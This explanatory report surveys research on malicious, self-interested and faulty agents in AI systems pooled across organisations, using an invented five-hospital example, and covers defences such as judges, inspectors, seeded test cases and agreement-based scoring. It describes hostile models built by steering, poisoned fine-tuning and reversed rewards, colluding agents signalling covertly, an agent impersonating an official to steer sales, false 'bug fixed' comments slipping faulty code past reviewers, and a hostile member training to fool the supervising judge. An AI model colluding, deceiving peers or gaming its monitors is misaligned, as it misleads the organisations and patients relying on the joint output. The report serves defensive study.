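# Detecting and isolating malicious or incompetent participants in AI systems shared by several organisations

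## What is being pooled, and who can spoil it?

Organisations can connect their AI models to produce a single answer. Banks looking for fraud might do this, as might hospitals or the firms along a supply chain. Each organisation supplies either a model or an agent, which is a language model that can send messages and take actions as well as write text. An aggregator, which is a rule or another model, combines the separate outputs into one result. A participant is an organisation together with the model it supplies, and its contribution is what it hands over each time.

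No member of the group controls the other members' models. A model may be incompetent, malicious, or reliable except on questions that affect its owner's income.

This report uses an invented example throughout. Five hospitals each supply a diagnostic agent tuned on their own patients' records. A doctor at any of the five can submit a case, and the joint system returns one diagnosis. Each hospital keeps its own records and has its own lawyers and reasons for joining.

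The case for pooling models, made in *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2025), is that any single language model underrepresents some kinds of data, some skills and some people. Experimental support for pooling is patchy. For *MoCo*, Feng, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a software library of 26 collaboration methods and tested them on two pools of three models each. Collaboration beat the models working alone in 61.0% of the combinations of models and tasks, with gains of up to 25.8% from the best methods, but it brought no improvement in the rest. They also kept the pool at eight models and varied how many were distinct, from eight copies of one model to eight different models, and results improved with variety. At least one of the two main pools consisted of small models (seven or eight billion parameters each), and the exact figures may not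 carry over to large ones. But if the gain comes from variety, a hospital has reason to want outsiders' models, which it cannot vouch for, rather than five copies of its own.

### Ways of pooling

The shallowest method is a router, a program that reads each query and picks one model to answer it. To train a router, developers run every candidate model on questions with known answers, record which model did best on each, and teach the router to predict the best one. A photograph of a skin lesion might then go only to the third hospital's agent, and that agent's answer would be the joint result. A cascade instead tries the models in a fixed order, and each passes the query on if its word probabilities show that it is uncertain. If a model gives a wrong answer with high confidence, the query goes no further and that answer becomes the joint result.

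Agents can also exchange text. In a debate, each agent answers alone, then reads the others' answers and revises its own. After a few rounds, a model summarises the final answers. In variants, agents criticise one another's drafts or simply vote. Exchanging text makes one participant's output part of another's input, and Feng and colleagues list the spread of errors between models among the method's weaknesses.

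A deeper method works inside the writing of each sentence. A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. If $n$ models share a vocabulary, an aggregator can average these probabilities,

$$p(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(w),$$

and choose the next token from the average. Suppose that four of the hospitals' agents give "pneumonia" a probability of 0.7 and "embolism" 0.1, while the fifth puts everything on "embolism". The averages are 0.56 and 0.28, and "pneumonia" remains the likelier word. With five models, no single one can move any probability by more than a fifth at a given step.

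Merging goes further and combines the models' weights, the numbers set during training. One method in the *MoCo* library, called greedy soup, ranks the models on a test set, starts with the best, and adds the others one at a time to a running average, keeping each only if the averaged model improves. The models usually need to have the same architecture. Merging leaves a single model, so if it later misses a tumour, nobody can tell from its answer whose contribution was to blame.

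Federated learning, finally, pools the training itself. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced it for mobile phones, whose owners' messages and photographs they did not want to collect centrally. A server sends the current model to the members. Each trains it for a while on its own data and sends back the changed model, but never the data. The server then averages,

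$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k},$$

where $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the model that member $k$ returns, $n_k$ is the number of examples it trained on, and $n$ is the total. Then the next round begins. A hospital with half of all the records has half of the say. The server never sees those records, so without some further check it has to take both the count and the quality of the training on trust. McMahan and colleagues knew that a real system would meet members who send corrupted updates, and they explicitly left that problem aside.

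### Four kinds of participant

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that answer questions with a definite right answer and pass their answers to their neighbours. It distinguishes reliable agents from two kinds of unreliable ones, faulty and adversarial. A faulty agent follows the rules of the exchange but produces wrong or noisy answers because it lacks the ability or malfunctions. An adversarial agent breaks the rules at will, for example by giving wrong answers on purpose or giving different neighbours different answers.

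Their term for both faulty and adversarial agents is Byzantine. It comes from a 1982 paper on computer reliability, *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease compared the parts of a computer system to generals around an enemy city who must agree on a plan but can communicate only by messenger. Some of the generals are traitors who "may do anything they wish", such as sending "attack" to one colleague and "retreat" to another. With unsigned messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total. The definition is deliberately broad, because a method that survives any behaviour need not predict which behaviour will occur. Taken literally, it is perhaps too broad for language models. Lee and colleagues count an agent as Byzantine if it sends unreliable information in even one round, and every language model eventually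 gets something wrong. It is more workable to count a participant as faulty only if it is *often* wrong.

A participant may also be self-interested, favouring its owner without being broken or malicious. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) covers this case for computer services that span several administrations. It keeps "Byzantine" for nodes that are broken, misconfigured or malicious, and adds "rational" nodes, which depart from the protocol when they gain by doing so. Suppose one of the five hospitals runs a profitable heart clinic, and its agent recommends referral there a little too readily. The agent's advice on a rash or a broken wrist is as good as any other's. Self-interest needs separate treatment because the remedies differ. A fine or a lost contract makes bias less profitable for a self-interested member, but it may not deter a saboteur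 who wants the joint diagnosis to be wrong.

From outside, a faulty participant and an adversarial one can look exactly alike. If an agent reports that a malignant lesion is benign, its training images may all have come from one type of camera, or somebody may have retrained it to miss that kind of lesion. The other four hospitals receive the same message in both cases, so Lee and colleagues assume that the other agents cannot tell error from manipulation. More observations are of limited help, because an adversary can imitate the error pattern of a merely mediocre model.

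For the experiments in *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) made models hostile in four ways. They put harmful instructions into the prompt, shifted the model's internal activity in a harmful direction as it ran, trained it further on wrong answers, or trained it with a reversed reward signal. A model altered in any of these ways need not show obvious signs of it, and its owner may not know. Attackers have planted models with hidden backdoors on Hugging Face, a public site for downloading models, so a hospital could supply a hostile agent in good faith.

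The difference between faulty and adversarial agents still matters after the others notice that something is wrong. Lee and colleagues call faulty agents "temporary" Byzantine agents because exchanges with better-informed neighbours may eventually correct them. If the others give an adversarial agent the same time to recover, it will use that time to continue doing harm.

### What the others can see

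How well anyone can tell participants apart depends on what they can inspect. At a minimum, they can inspect the final answer. If a hospital's agent shares only "benign" or "malignant", the other hospitals can compare that with their own agents' answers and, perhaps months later, with the pathology report.

A full transcript reveals more, including the reasoning an agent offered, what it told each of its peers, and how it changed its position after reading theirs. A reviewer can check whether the reasoning supports the conclusion, or catch an agent that told two hospitals different things if the hospitals compare the messages they received. The model's weights and its internal activity as it runs reveal the most. A hospital that holds the weights can privately test the model on any case, as often as it likes.

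In practice, inspectors mostly have only text to examine. Feng and colleagues observe that much of the research on collaboration works at the level of text, probably in part because the owners of closed models let outsiders only send queries and read replies. Merging requires access to the weights and models that match, but independent organisations have often picked different ones. In federated learning, unusually, the coordinator sees the changes to the model but not the data behind them.

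More visibility is not always safer. A model update can leak the records that produced it. McMahan and colleagues point out that, for one simple kind of text model, the update reveals exactly which words a user has typed. A saboteur can also read an open transcript and learn what the other participants find convincing.

### What separate owners change

If one hospital ran all five agents, most of this would be an engineering problem. The hospital could read every log, open every model, and switch off any agent it disliked. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Seven Security Challenges in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, ask what becomes of this when each agent belongs to a different organisation (a "domain" in their vocabulary). No common authority remains to confirm who an agent is or to settle a dispute. Each owner keeps its own logs, so nobody can follow an error from the diagnosis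 back to its source. And new agents may join while the work is going on, before anyone has examined them. From this they derive seven challenges:

1. Unvetted grouping: agents form temporary teams at run time, and nobody has tested the combination.
2. Collusion: agents have to cooperate, so a ban on coordination would ban the useful kind too. In one scenario a purchasing agent signals to a partner by writing a price as 12.450 instead of 12.45.
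3. Conflicting incentives: a drug company's agent advises a hospital's agent and steers it towards the company's own products.
4. Drift through self-tuning: organisations share updates to their models, and one poisoned set of training labels gradually distorts the partners' models as well.
5. Lost provenance: a trading agent acts on a doctored forecast from another firm, and neither firm's records contain the whole chain.
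6. Context bypass: a contractor asks the payroll agent for the highest salary in a department and the personnel agent who earns it. Each answer is harmless alone.
7. Confidentiality against integrity: if every intermediate result stays encrypted, nobody can vouch for the final one, and a patient can alter the dose on a prescription.

These scenarios from the paper are hypothetical. In the full version of the drug company example, the company's agent impersonates a senior medical director and invents clinical guidelines to increase sales, which shows that a participant acting out of self-interest can use the same methods as an attacker.

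Existing collaborations are much more orderly than this. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people who work on federated learning between organisations, many of them in healthcare and finance. All of them described projects that run on legal contracts between organisations with an established relationship. In every deployment, a single trusted party coordinated the work, which is close to a common authority. The contracts set penalties for violations, but Kuo and colleagues note that they add no defence against an attack. The injured party can use them to retaliate afterwards, but only if it can find out who did the damage. The interviews concern joint training rather than agents that talk to one another, so they do not refute Ko and colleagues. They suggest that five real hospitals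 would start with a contract and a coordinator, and that the fully ownerless network is one end of a range.

Ko and colleagues also propose measurements and countermeasures but tested none of them. They give three metrics for each challenge, mostly simple ratios, such as the share of agents that passed vetting before they joined. An operator could set a threshold and halt the system when a ratio falls below, say, 0.9. Some of these metrics would be hard to compute in the setting the paper describes. The provenance metric, for example, counts how many outputs a script can trace to their source, but the script would need the logs that each owner keeps private.

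One proposed countermeasure for unvetted groups of agents is a "trust ledger". Each agent would keep a score for every peer and update it based on the consistency of the peer's messages, its error rate and any rule violations. The system would give high-scoring agents priority in the conversation and demote or quarantine low-scoring ones. Newcomers could consult signed snapshots of the scores without seeing anyone's private logs.

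The idea gives one mechanism four separate jobs. Someone has to *judge* each contribution, then *score* the participant on its record of judgements. The aggregator has to *combine* the contributions, giving more weight to participants with better scores. And the group has to decide when to *isolate* a participant, by cutting its weight, blocking its messages, or suspending or removing it. A mistake in one job affects the jobs that follow. The ledger relies on error rates, which can be calculated only if somebody knows the right diagnosis. If four hospitals' agents share a blind spot and the fifth does not, a ledger that treats disagreement as error will lower the fifth agent's score each time it correctly disagrees, and may eventually isolate the best agent in the group.

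## How much damage can one bad participant do?

Scoring and isolating members takes effort and can exclude a good member by mistake, so it matters how much harm one bad member does if nobody intervenes. Yang and colleagues measured this for eight ways of pooling models. Their group had five honest members, each a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (a small open model from Alibaba) trained further on different material, such as mathematics or Python code. They then added a sixth model of one of their four hostile kinds. The "steered" attacker below is the one whose internal activity they had shifted.

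The eight methods come in pairs. Two are routers, one built on a language model and the other on a graph neural network (a network that learns from links between items, here queries and models). Two exchange text: a debate, and a feedback scheme in which three peers comment on each draft. Two work on the scores from which a model computes its next-token probabilities. One of these averages the scores. The other, contrastive decoding, pushes the best model's scores away from the worst model's,

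$$L = L_{\text{best}} + \lambda\,(L_{\text{best}} - L_{\text{worst}}),$$

with $\lambda = 0.2$. The last two merge weights: greedy soup, and DARE TIES, which discards part of what each model learned in its extra training and merges the rest.

The table shows each setting's average score, from 0 to 100, across ten benchmarks covering safety, reasoning, knowledge, coding and following instructions. Yang and colleagues did not run the prompted and steered attackers in the last four methods.

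| Method | No attacker | Prompted | Steered | Wrong answers | Reversed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model router | 60.7 | 60.8 | 49.3 | 55.4 | 52.2 |
| Graph router | 54.5 | 52.7 | 36.4 | 46.6 | 47.9 |
| Debate | 57.8 | 56.3 | 56.0 | 54.2 | 56.7 |
| Feedback | 46.3 | 45.6 | 44.8 | 43.0 | 51.5 |
| Averaged scores | 48.7 | – | – | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Contrastive decoding | 43.8 | – | – | 42.2 | 40.6 |
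| Greedy soup | 54.7 | – | – | 54.7 | 55.5 |
| DARE TIES | 61.1 | – | – | 59.7 | 58.2 |

Routing suffered most, because whichever model the router picks supplies the whole answer. The steered attacker cut the graph router's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 73.8 to 26.0. The attacker solved none of these problems when tested alone, so if the honest models did as well as before on their share, the router must have sent it almost two-thirds of the questions. The attacker scored below 3% alone on eight of the ten benchmarks, so a hospital that tried it on a dozen old cases would have refused to connect it.

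"Deeper" collaboration, through probabilities or weights, is more robust on average, as Yang and colleagues conclude, but depth may not be the reason. Greedy soup keeps only models that help, and averaging limits how far one model can move the result. Where a deep method lacks such a limit, the damage can be severe. The attacker with the reversed reward cut contrastive decoding's score on GSM8K from 56.5 to 22.0, and DARE TIES's score on a set of graph problems from 51.8 to 14.5.

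Some scores in the table rise when the attacker joins. Adding any sixth model changes which model the router picks and which models comment on which drafts, so differences of a point or two probably mean little.

The five honest models were also very similar to one another, so Yang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with five models of seven or eight billion parameters from different families, using the graph router and debate on GSM8K alone. Performance fell in five of the eight settings. With the steered attacker, for example, debate fell from 73.7 to 54.1. Performance rose in the other three settings, once from 56.9 to 79.1. A gain of 22 points from adding a hostile model suggests that the router's choices were already unstable. The results support the claim that the danger is not limited to Qwen models, but they are too noisy to show how large it is in a mixed group.

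More attackers do more harm. With five malicious models in the pool, performance fell by 88.0% on CocoNot (which tests whether a model declines requests it should decline), by 58.9% on GSM8K and by 51.5% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Attackers that all misbehaved in the same way did more damage than a varied set. In *TodyComm* (2026), which tested six agents that communicate over several rounds, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 76.9% with no adversary to 69.0% with two, 56.6% with three and 45.9% with four.

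### Repairing the damage

Yang and colleagues tested two ways to repair the routers and the text-based systems against the steered attacker and the one with the reversed reward. The first used no outside supervisor. In debate and feedback, the models voted on which of their peers looked suspicious and excluded them. The language-model router picked at random between its two best candidates, and the graph router used its second choice when it was unsure of the first. The second approach added an outside supervisor, which rated each model's initial answer and switched off the models with the lowest scores. The supervisor was either an ordinary Qwen model acting as judge or a reward model, which is a network trained to score answers by how much people would like them.

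Average recovery, meaning the repaired score as a share of the clean score, was 95.31%. A system that lost little in the attack does well on this measure even if the repair regained nothing. Attacked systems with no repair already score about 84% on it, if any score above the clean one counts as 100%. On that basis, the repairs undid roughly 70% of the damage, which is still a good result. Repairs with an outside supervisor did better than those without one, and the different supervisors performed about equally well. On CocoNot, average recovery was only about 89%. The graph router, which had scored 61.3 there before the attack, never got back above 50.

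On a set of coding problems, the language-model router scored 89.3 without an attacker and 83.6 with one. An attempted repair, picking at random between the top two candidates, lowered the score further to 72.1. The router had presumably learned which model was the best programmer, and the random choice passed over that model about half the time. A group can therefore lose more by distrusting its best member than it would by tolerating a bad one.

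It is also hard to tell how much of the supervisors' success comes from removing attackers. Under the judge, the feedback system rose to 87.9 on the same coding problems, well above the 64.3 it scored before any attacker was added. Part of the recovery evidently comes from removing weak honest models, because the judge switches off the lowest scorers whether or not they are hostile. A group without attackers under the same judge would be a fairer baseline.

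The judges also had an easy task, because the reward model used as supervisor came from the same source as the attacker's reversed reward. Yang and colleagues had therefore trained the attacker to produce exactly what this judge scores low. A hospital that wanted to do harm would train its agent to score well with the judge. The next section discusses how even honest mistakes can mislead a judge that doesn't have the correct answer.

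### Why some teams contain errors

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, studied how much a team's structure matters when one agent is faulty. They took six existing systems built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o (OpenAI models from 2022 and 2024). In each, they either rewrote one agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes, or intercepted its messages and inserted errors, by default into a fifth of the lines. The teams wrote code, solved trick arithmetic problems, translated sentences and compared pairs of answers.

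Teams that passed work down a line, from analyst to coder to tester, lost 23.7%. Flat teams, in which agents talk as equals, lost 10.5%, and hierarchical teams lost 5.5%. The ranking was the same for both models and both kinds of sabotage. The exact losses are less certain, because the paper's conclusion gives 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical teams under the two kinds of sabotage.

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's advantage to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the answer. In one of their hierarchical systems, two debaters answer the same question and a judge reads both answers. In a linear system, only one agent writes the program, so the tester has no other version to compare it with. This suggests that having a second attempt may matter more than having an agent in charge. A hierarchy can even increase the damage if the faulty agent is at the top. One coding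 team scored 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty coder, because an agent whose role is to carry out instructions tends to carry out bad ones too.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports a similar pattern for ordinary errors. Agents working independently amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a central coordinator that checked outputs before combining them. However, a coordinator may also lead the group to settle on a poor answer. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) draws on a theory by the organisation researchers Kocak, Levinthal and Puranam, in which hierarchies settle quickly and may stop searching too soon, while flat teams drift towards vague averages. If the lead hospital's agent favours pneumonia from the start, the others may never propose an embolism.

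In a few of Huang and colleagues' tests, inserted errors improved the result, by up to 12.1%. In one case, an agent spotted an obvious inserted bug and asked for a correction, and the rewrite also fixed an older bug that nobody had noticed. Subtle errors had no such benefit. Code that ran but did the wrong thing caused more damage than code with broken syntax. Adding a comment claiming the bug had been fixed was enough to get faulty code past the other agents.

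Huang and colleagues tested two reviewing roles as remedies. A "Challenger" is an ordinary agent with an added instruction to question what it receives, and an "Inspector" is an extra agent that intercepts messages and corrects them. In a linear coding team, sabotaged instructions cut accuracy from 76.2% to 43.3%. Challengers raised it to 70.7%, an Inspector to 74.4%, and the two together to 75.0%. Together they therefore recovered 96.4% of the lost accuracy, which is a stricter measure than Yang and colleagues' recovery. But all the agents ran on the same underlying model, so each could do roughly any other's job, whereas a dermatology agent may be a poor inspector of a cardiology agent's work. The Inspector in this test was also designed to be honest.

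### Agents that can act

The agents in the studies described so far mostly wrote answers. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tests teams of four agents that also have tools, in simulated settings such as a law firm, a newsroom and a hospital. The benchmark includes three attacks from inside the team. A "Byzantine" agent produces wrong or nonsensical output to derail the work, a narrower meaning than the term usually has. Colluding agents secretly pursue a harmful goal together. Contradicting agents have similar jobs and give conflicting advice so that the task fails.

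Averaged over ten models, these attacks succeeded in the following percentages of cases in AutoGen, a toolkit for building agent teams:

| Team structure | Byzantine agent | Collusion, full success | Collusion, at least one agent succeeds | Contradicting agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead agent assigns the work | 44 | 4 | 22 | 10 |
| Agents take fixed turns | 47 | 13 | 34 | 23 |
| Agents hand over to one another | 47 | 3 | 22 | 14 |

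Single Byzantine agents succeeded far more often than colluding pairs, but much of the gap comes from how success was defined. A Byzantine agent succeeds if the output misleads or the task fails, while collusion counts as a full success only if both agents carry out their part. In many of the failed collusion attempts, one of the two agents did use its harmful tool, and even one unauthorised deletion of patient records is serious. The results also depend on a language model's judgements of which attacks succeeded. Kavathekar and colleagues checked these judgements against human labels on 140 logs and found good agreement for collusion (an F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, of 90%) but weaker agreement for contradicting agents (75%).

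A lead agent helped against contradiction, as Huang and colleagues' results would suggest, but helped little against a Byzantine agent. Kavathekar and colleagues add that the lead agent is a single point of failure. The organisation that supplies it therefore has much more power than the other members.

Agents can also do harm by preventing any decision. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of small Qwen3 models to agree on a number, with nothing at stake. When one to four saboteurs joined eight honest agents, the group usually ran out of time without agreeing, and seldom agreed on a corrupted value. Even all-honest groups reached valid agreement in just 41.6% of runs. In groups without saboteurs, warning the larger model that there might be some lowered its rate of valid agreement from 75.4% to 59.1%.

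### Do stronger models resist?

These failures also occur in large, recent models. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Each had to find a safe download among malicious websites, choose the best deal in a list that included a scam, or pick the one code change that fixed a security hole. Without advice, the models succeeded about 70% of the time. A malicious adviser, played by GPT-5, lowered that by 40.6 percentage points on average, and a helpful adviser raised it by 19.9 points.

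The models could tell good advice from bad. When asked to rate the advised action from −1 to 1, they gave harmful advice an average of −0.47 and helpful advice 0.54. Robinson and colleagues attribute the failure to naive trust, because the models could judge the advice but did not do so unprompted. Their remedy uses one query to extract the recommended action, another to rate that action without seeing the adviser's arguments, and a third to choose an action as if there were no adviser. A formula then weighs the results. This regained 36.4 points under malicious advice but lost 17.2 points under helpful advice, nearly the whole benefit of having an adviser. A simple warning in the prompt regained 18.1 points and lost 15.6. The study used only 24 tasks, and the adviser always knew the right answer, so the exact figures may not hold in other tests.

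Kavathekar and colleagues also tried an agent that relied on persuasion alone, and it never succeeded. The two results may be compatible, because the persuader in *TAMAS* had to talk other agents into harmful actions, whereas Robinson and colleagues' adviser recommended a wrong choice within a task the model was already doing. A hostile hospital could likewise argue for the wrong diagnosis.

A strong final model does not fully compensate for a bad contributor. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (2025) examines a layered system in which some models draft answers and a final model combines them. One deceptive drafter lowered the system's win rate in comparisons by about five or six percentage points, whether the final model had 8, 70 or 405 billion parameters.

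A participant can do damage through incompetence alone. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, planted forged records among genuine files and asked commercial coding agents questions about them. In one test, a strong Claude model that read the files itself accepted the forgery in 1 of 180 cases. When it delegated the reading to a weaker Claude model, the team accepted the forgery in 75 cases. With a helper as strong as itself, it made no such errors. The weaker model's summaries often left out the signs of forgery, so the stronger model never saw them.

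The title overstates the result, since the team failed in fewer cases than the 136 that the weak model failed when reading alone. Still, a hospital with an excellent lead agent should worry about what its partners' agents leave out as well as what they get wrong.

### What exam questions leave out

Results from newer models make the basic danger hard to dismiss, but most of the detailed comparisons, including the ranking of routing, debate and merging, used models with about seven billion parameters. Yang and colleagues also capped each answer at 256 tokens. Their percentages are not a reliable guide to a network of large agents that work on a case for days.

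The benchmark questions also limit what these experiments can show, because most have known answers that let researchers count the damage afterwards. A joint diagnosis may have no agreed answer for months, and a wrong one can lead to irreversible treatment. The main attackers in Yang and colleagues' experiments also did not adapt to the group's responses.

Averages can also hide the harm that matters most. Suppose one hospital's agent always misses a tumour found in one case in 500, and the joint system follows the agent every time. If the system previously caught that tumour, its average accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points, far less than the changes Yang and colleagues reported when a hostile model happened to improve the score.

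## How can an output be judged when the right answer is unknown?

A hospital that needs a diagnosis today cannot wait months for the pathology report, so the joint system has to judge each contribution on the evidence available when that contribution arrives. Some kinds of evidence are much stronger than others.

### Direct checks and seeded questions

The strongest evidence comes from checks that do not rely on anyone's opinion. If an agent writes a program, the other members can run it on test inputs, although a program can pass every test and still fail on inputs nobody thought to include. If an agent submits a formal mathematical proof, a proof checker can verify every step, even if nobody trusts the agent. In a diagnosis, software can confirm that a recommended dose is within the permitted range, or that a blood result quoted in the reasoning appears in the patient's record, but it cannot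 confirm that a shadow on a scan is an embolism.

When the right answer is unknown, the group can still test the agent with seeded questions, which are cases with known answers mixed in with live ones. Ideally, the agent cannot tell the two apart. Firms that pay online workers to label data use the same method to find careless workers. The five hospitals could use old cases with a confirmed diagnosis.

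Suppose a good agent is right 90% of the time and a poor one 70%. On ten seeded questions, their expected scores are nine and seven, and luck easily hides a gap of two. If the group fails any agent with two or more wrong answers, it will fail the good agent 26% of the time and pass the poor one 15% of the time. The number of questions needed to separate accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ is roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{z\left(\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}+\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}\right)}{p_1-p_2}\right)^2,$$

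where $z$ is 1.64 if the group accepts a 5% risk of each kind of mistake. This gives 39. With 40 questions and a rule that eight wrong answers fail the test, the good agent fails about 4% of the time and the poor one passes about 6% of the time. Cutting both risks to 1% takes about 78 questions.

A good agent has a 4% chance of failing the 40-question test, so if all five hospitals supply good agents, the chance that at least one fails is about 19%. Rare failures are also hard to detect with random seeds. If an agent always misses a type of tumour found in one case in 500, a random set of 40 old cases has only an 8% chance of including one. The group would have to add such cases on purpose, which requires guessing where an agent might fail. The group will also use up its seeds, because each agent's owner can keep a copy of the questions.

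### Agreement between agents

Seeded questions measure an agent's usual accuracy, but an agent that is right 90% of the time still gets one live case in ten wrong. To judge its answer to a particular live case, the group can compare it with the other agents' answers to the same question. A plain majority vote gives every agent equal weight, even if some deserve more.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) proposes a way to estimate which agents deserve more trust without knowing the true answers. It was designed with patient records in mind. If the group knew the right answers, it could calculate each agent's error rate, and if it knew the error rates, it could work out the most likely answers. The method guesses one, calculates the other from it, and repeats.

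Suppose the five agents classify the same hundred lesions as benign or malignant. The method first takes the majority's answer to each as correct. Measured against those answers, suppose the agents of hospitals A and B are right 90% of the time and those of C, D and E 60%. On one lesion, A and B answer "malignant" and the other three answer "benign". If both answers were equally likely beforehand, and each agent is equally reliable on both, the odds that the lesion is malignant are

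$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.1}\right)^2 \times \left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^3 = 81 \times \frac{8}{27} = 24$$

to one, so the two better agents outvote the three weaker ones. The method updates every lesion in this way, recalculates the agents' accuracy from the new answers, and continues until the numbers settle.

The full version keeps a table for each agent, so that it can distinguish an agent that misses cancers from one that raises false alarms. The probability that $k$ is the right answer to case $i$ is

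$$P(k) \propto \pi_k \prod_j C^{(j)}_{k,\,\ell_{ij}},$$

where $\pi_k$ is how common $k$ is, $\ell_{ij}$ is agent $j$'s answer, and $C^{(j)}_{k,\ell}$ is the probability that agent $j$ answers $\ell$ when the truth is $k$. In a labelling task with some adversarial annotators, described in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), the method was six to seven percentage points more accurate than majority vote. Without the adversaries, its advantage was 3.0 to 3.5 points. One thing it leaves out, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) points out, is that some cases are harder than others.

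Multiplying the agents' probabilities is correct only if their errors are independent. Suppose instead that C, D and E all supply copies of one model, which always give the same answer and are right 70% of the time, while A and B are independent and right 90% of the time. The copies form a majority on every lesion, so the first pass gives them a perfect score. Agent A matches them when both are right (63% of cases) or both are wrong (3%), so its measured accuracy is 66%. Later passes do not correct this, because the method cannot distinguish agents that always agree from agents that are always right. The method's final answers are the copies' answers, which are 70% accurate, and it ranks the two best agents last.

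*Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) applied the method to four AI readers of administrative text and concluded that, without reference labels, it recovers at best the readers' consensus. Trusted answers can provide that reference. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) started the calculation from 400 examples labelled by people when combining the labels of two language models. The hospitals' seeded cases could serve the same purpose.

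### How often do models make the same mistake?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at questions that two models both got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random among the three wrong options. On a larger leaderboard of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

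Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. A group can rely on the best model instead of a vote only if it knows which model is best.

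Current large models have this problem too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. If two models each err 8% of the time, that correlation means both are wrong on about 5% of items, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues convert the average correlation $\bar\rho$ among $n$ models into an equivalent number of independent ones,

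$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

The three large models count as 1.4 independent judges. Five hospital agents with the same correlation between their errors would count as about 1.5. Ten judges built from five small open models had less correlated errors (0.21) and counted as 3.5. The formula measures lost information and does not predict how accurate a vote will be. A mixed panel of 11 large and small models counted as 3.8, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three large models alone.

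Models' errors overlap even more in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but that range comes from other research, so the comparison is loose.

Some overlap arises because some questions are hard. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, shows that conclusions about whether models agree "too much" can change drastically with the baseline for independence and the set of models compared. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, as measured by the small models' errors, and the correlation among the large models hardly changed on their main dataset. If every agent misses a patient's tumour, their agreement is misleading whether they share a flaw or the tumour is just hard to see.

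Agreement between different models is still some evidence that an answer is right. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used models from several families to choose among candidate answers, and their consensus did better than a single model acting as verifier. When the candidates came from a different generator, the consensus again did better on all seven benchmarks. Errors the models shared limited the consensus's accuracy, which a formula based on measured properties of the models predicted to within 2.8 percentage points on average.

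The practical advice is to recruit members whose models fail differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models in pairs by compressing their free-form answers. Two texts share patterns if they compress much better together than apart. Error overlap on separate exam questions averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete overlap. The association is modest, but the method needs only text, so it also works for closed models.

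A group could instead keep its members and discount the votes of models that err together. Hossain and colleagues built a selector that uses about 100 labelled examples to choose between such rules and a plain majority vote. On eight outside datasets about factual accuracy, it chose the majority vote every time.

### Peer prediction

Rewarding agreement also gives agents a reason to hide what they know. Suppose a disease is present in 10% of cases, and each agent independently reads a case correctly 80% of the time. An agent that sees signs of the disease should put the probability that a peer also sees them at only 38% (5/13). An agent that sees no signs should put it at 22% (8/37). If the group rewards matching answers, an agent that sees signs does better to report "no disease", since its peer will probably report the same.

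*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposes peer prediction, which treats each agent's report as a forecast of a peer's report. The operator needs to know the probabilities above. If the agent reports the disease, the operator records a 38% chance that the peer will also report it. If the agent reports no disease, the operator records a 22% chance that the peer will report the disease. The agent's pay depends on the forecast's accuracy. One suitable rule pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the peer's actual report.

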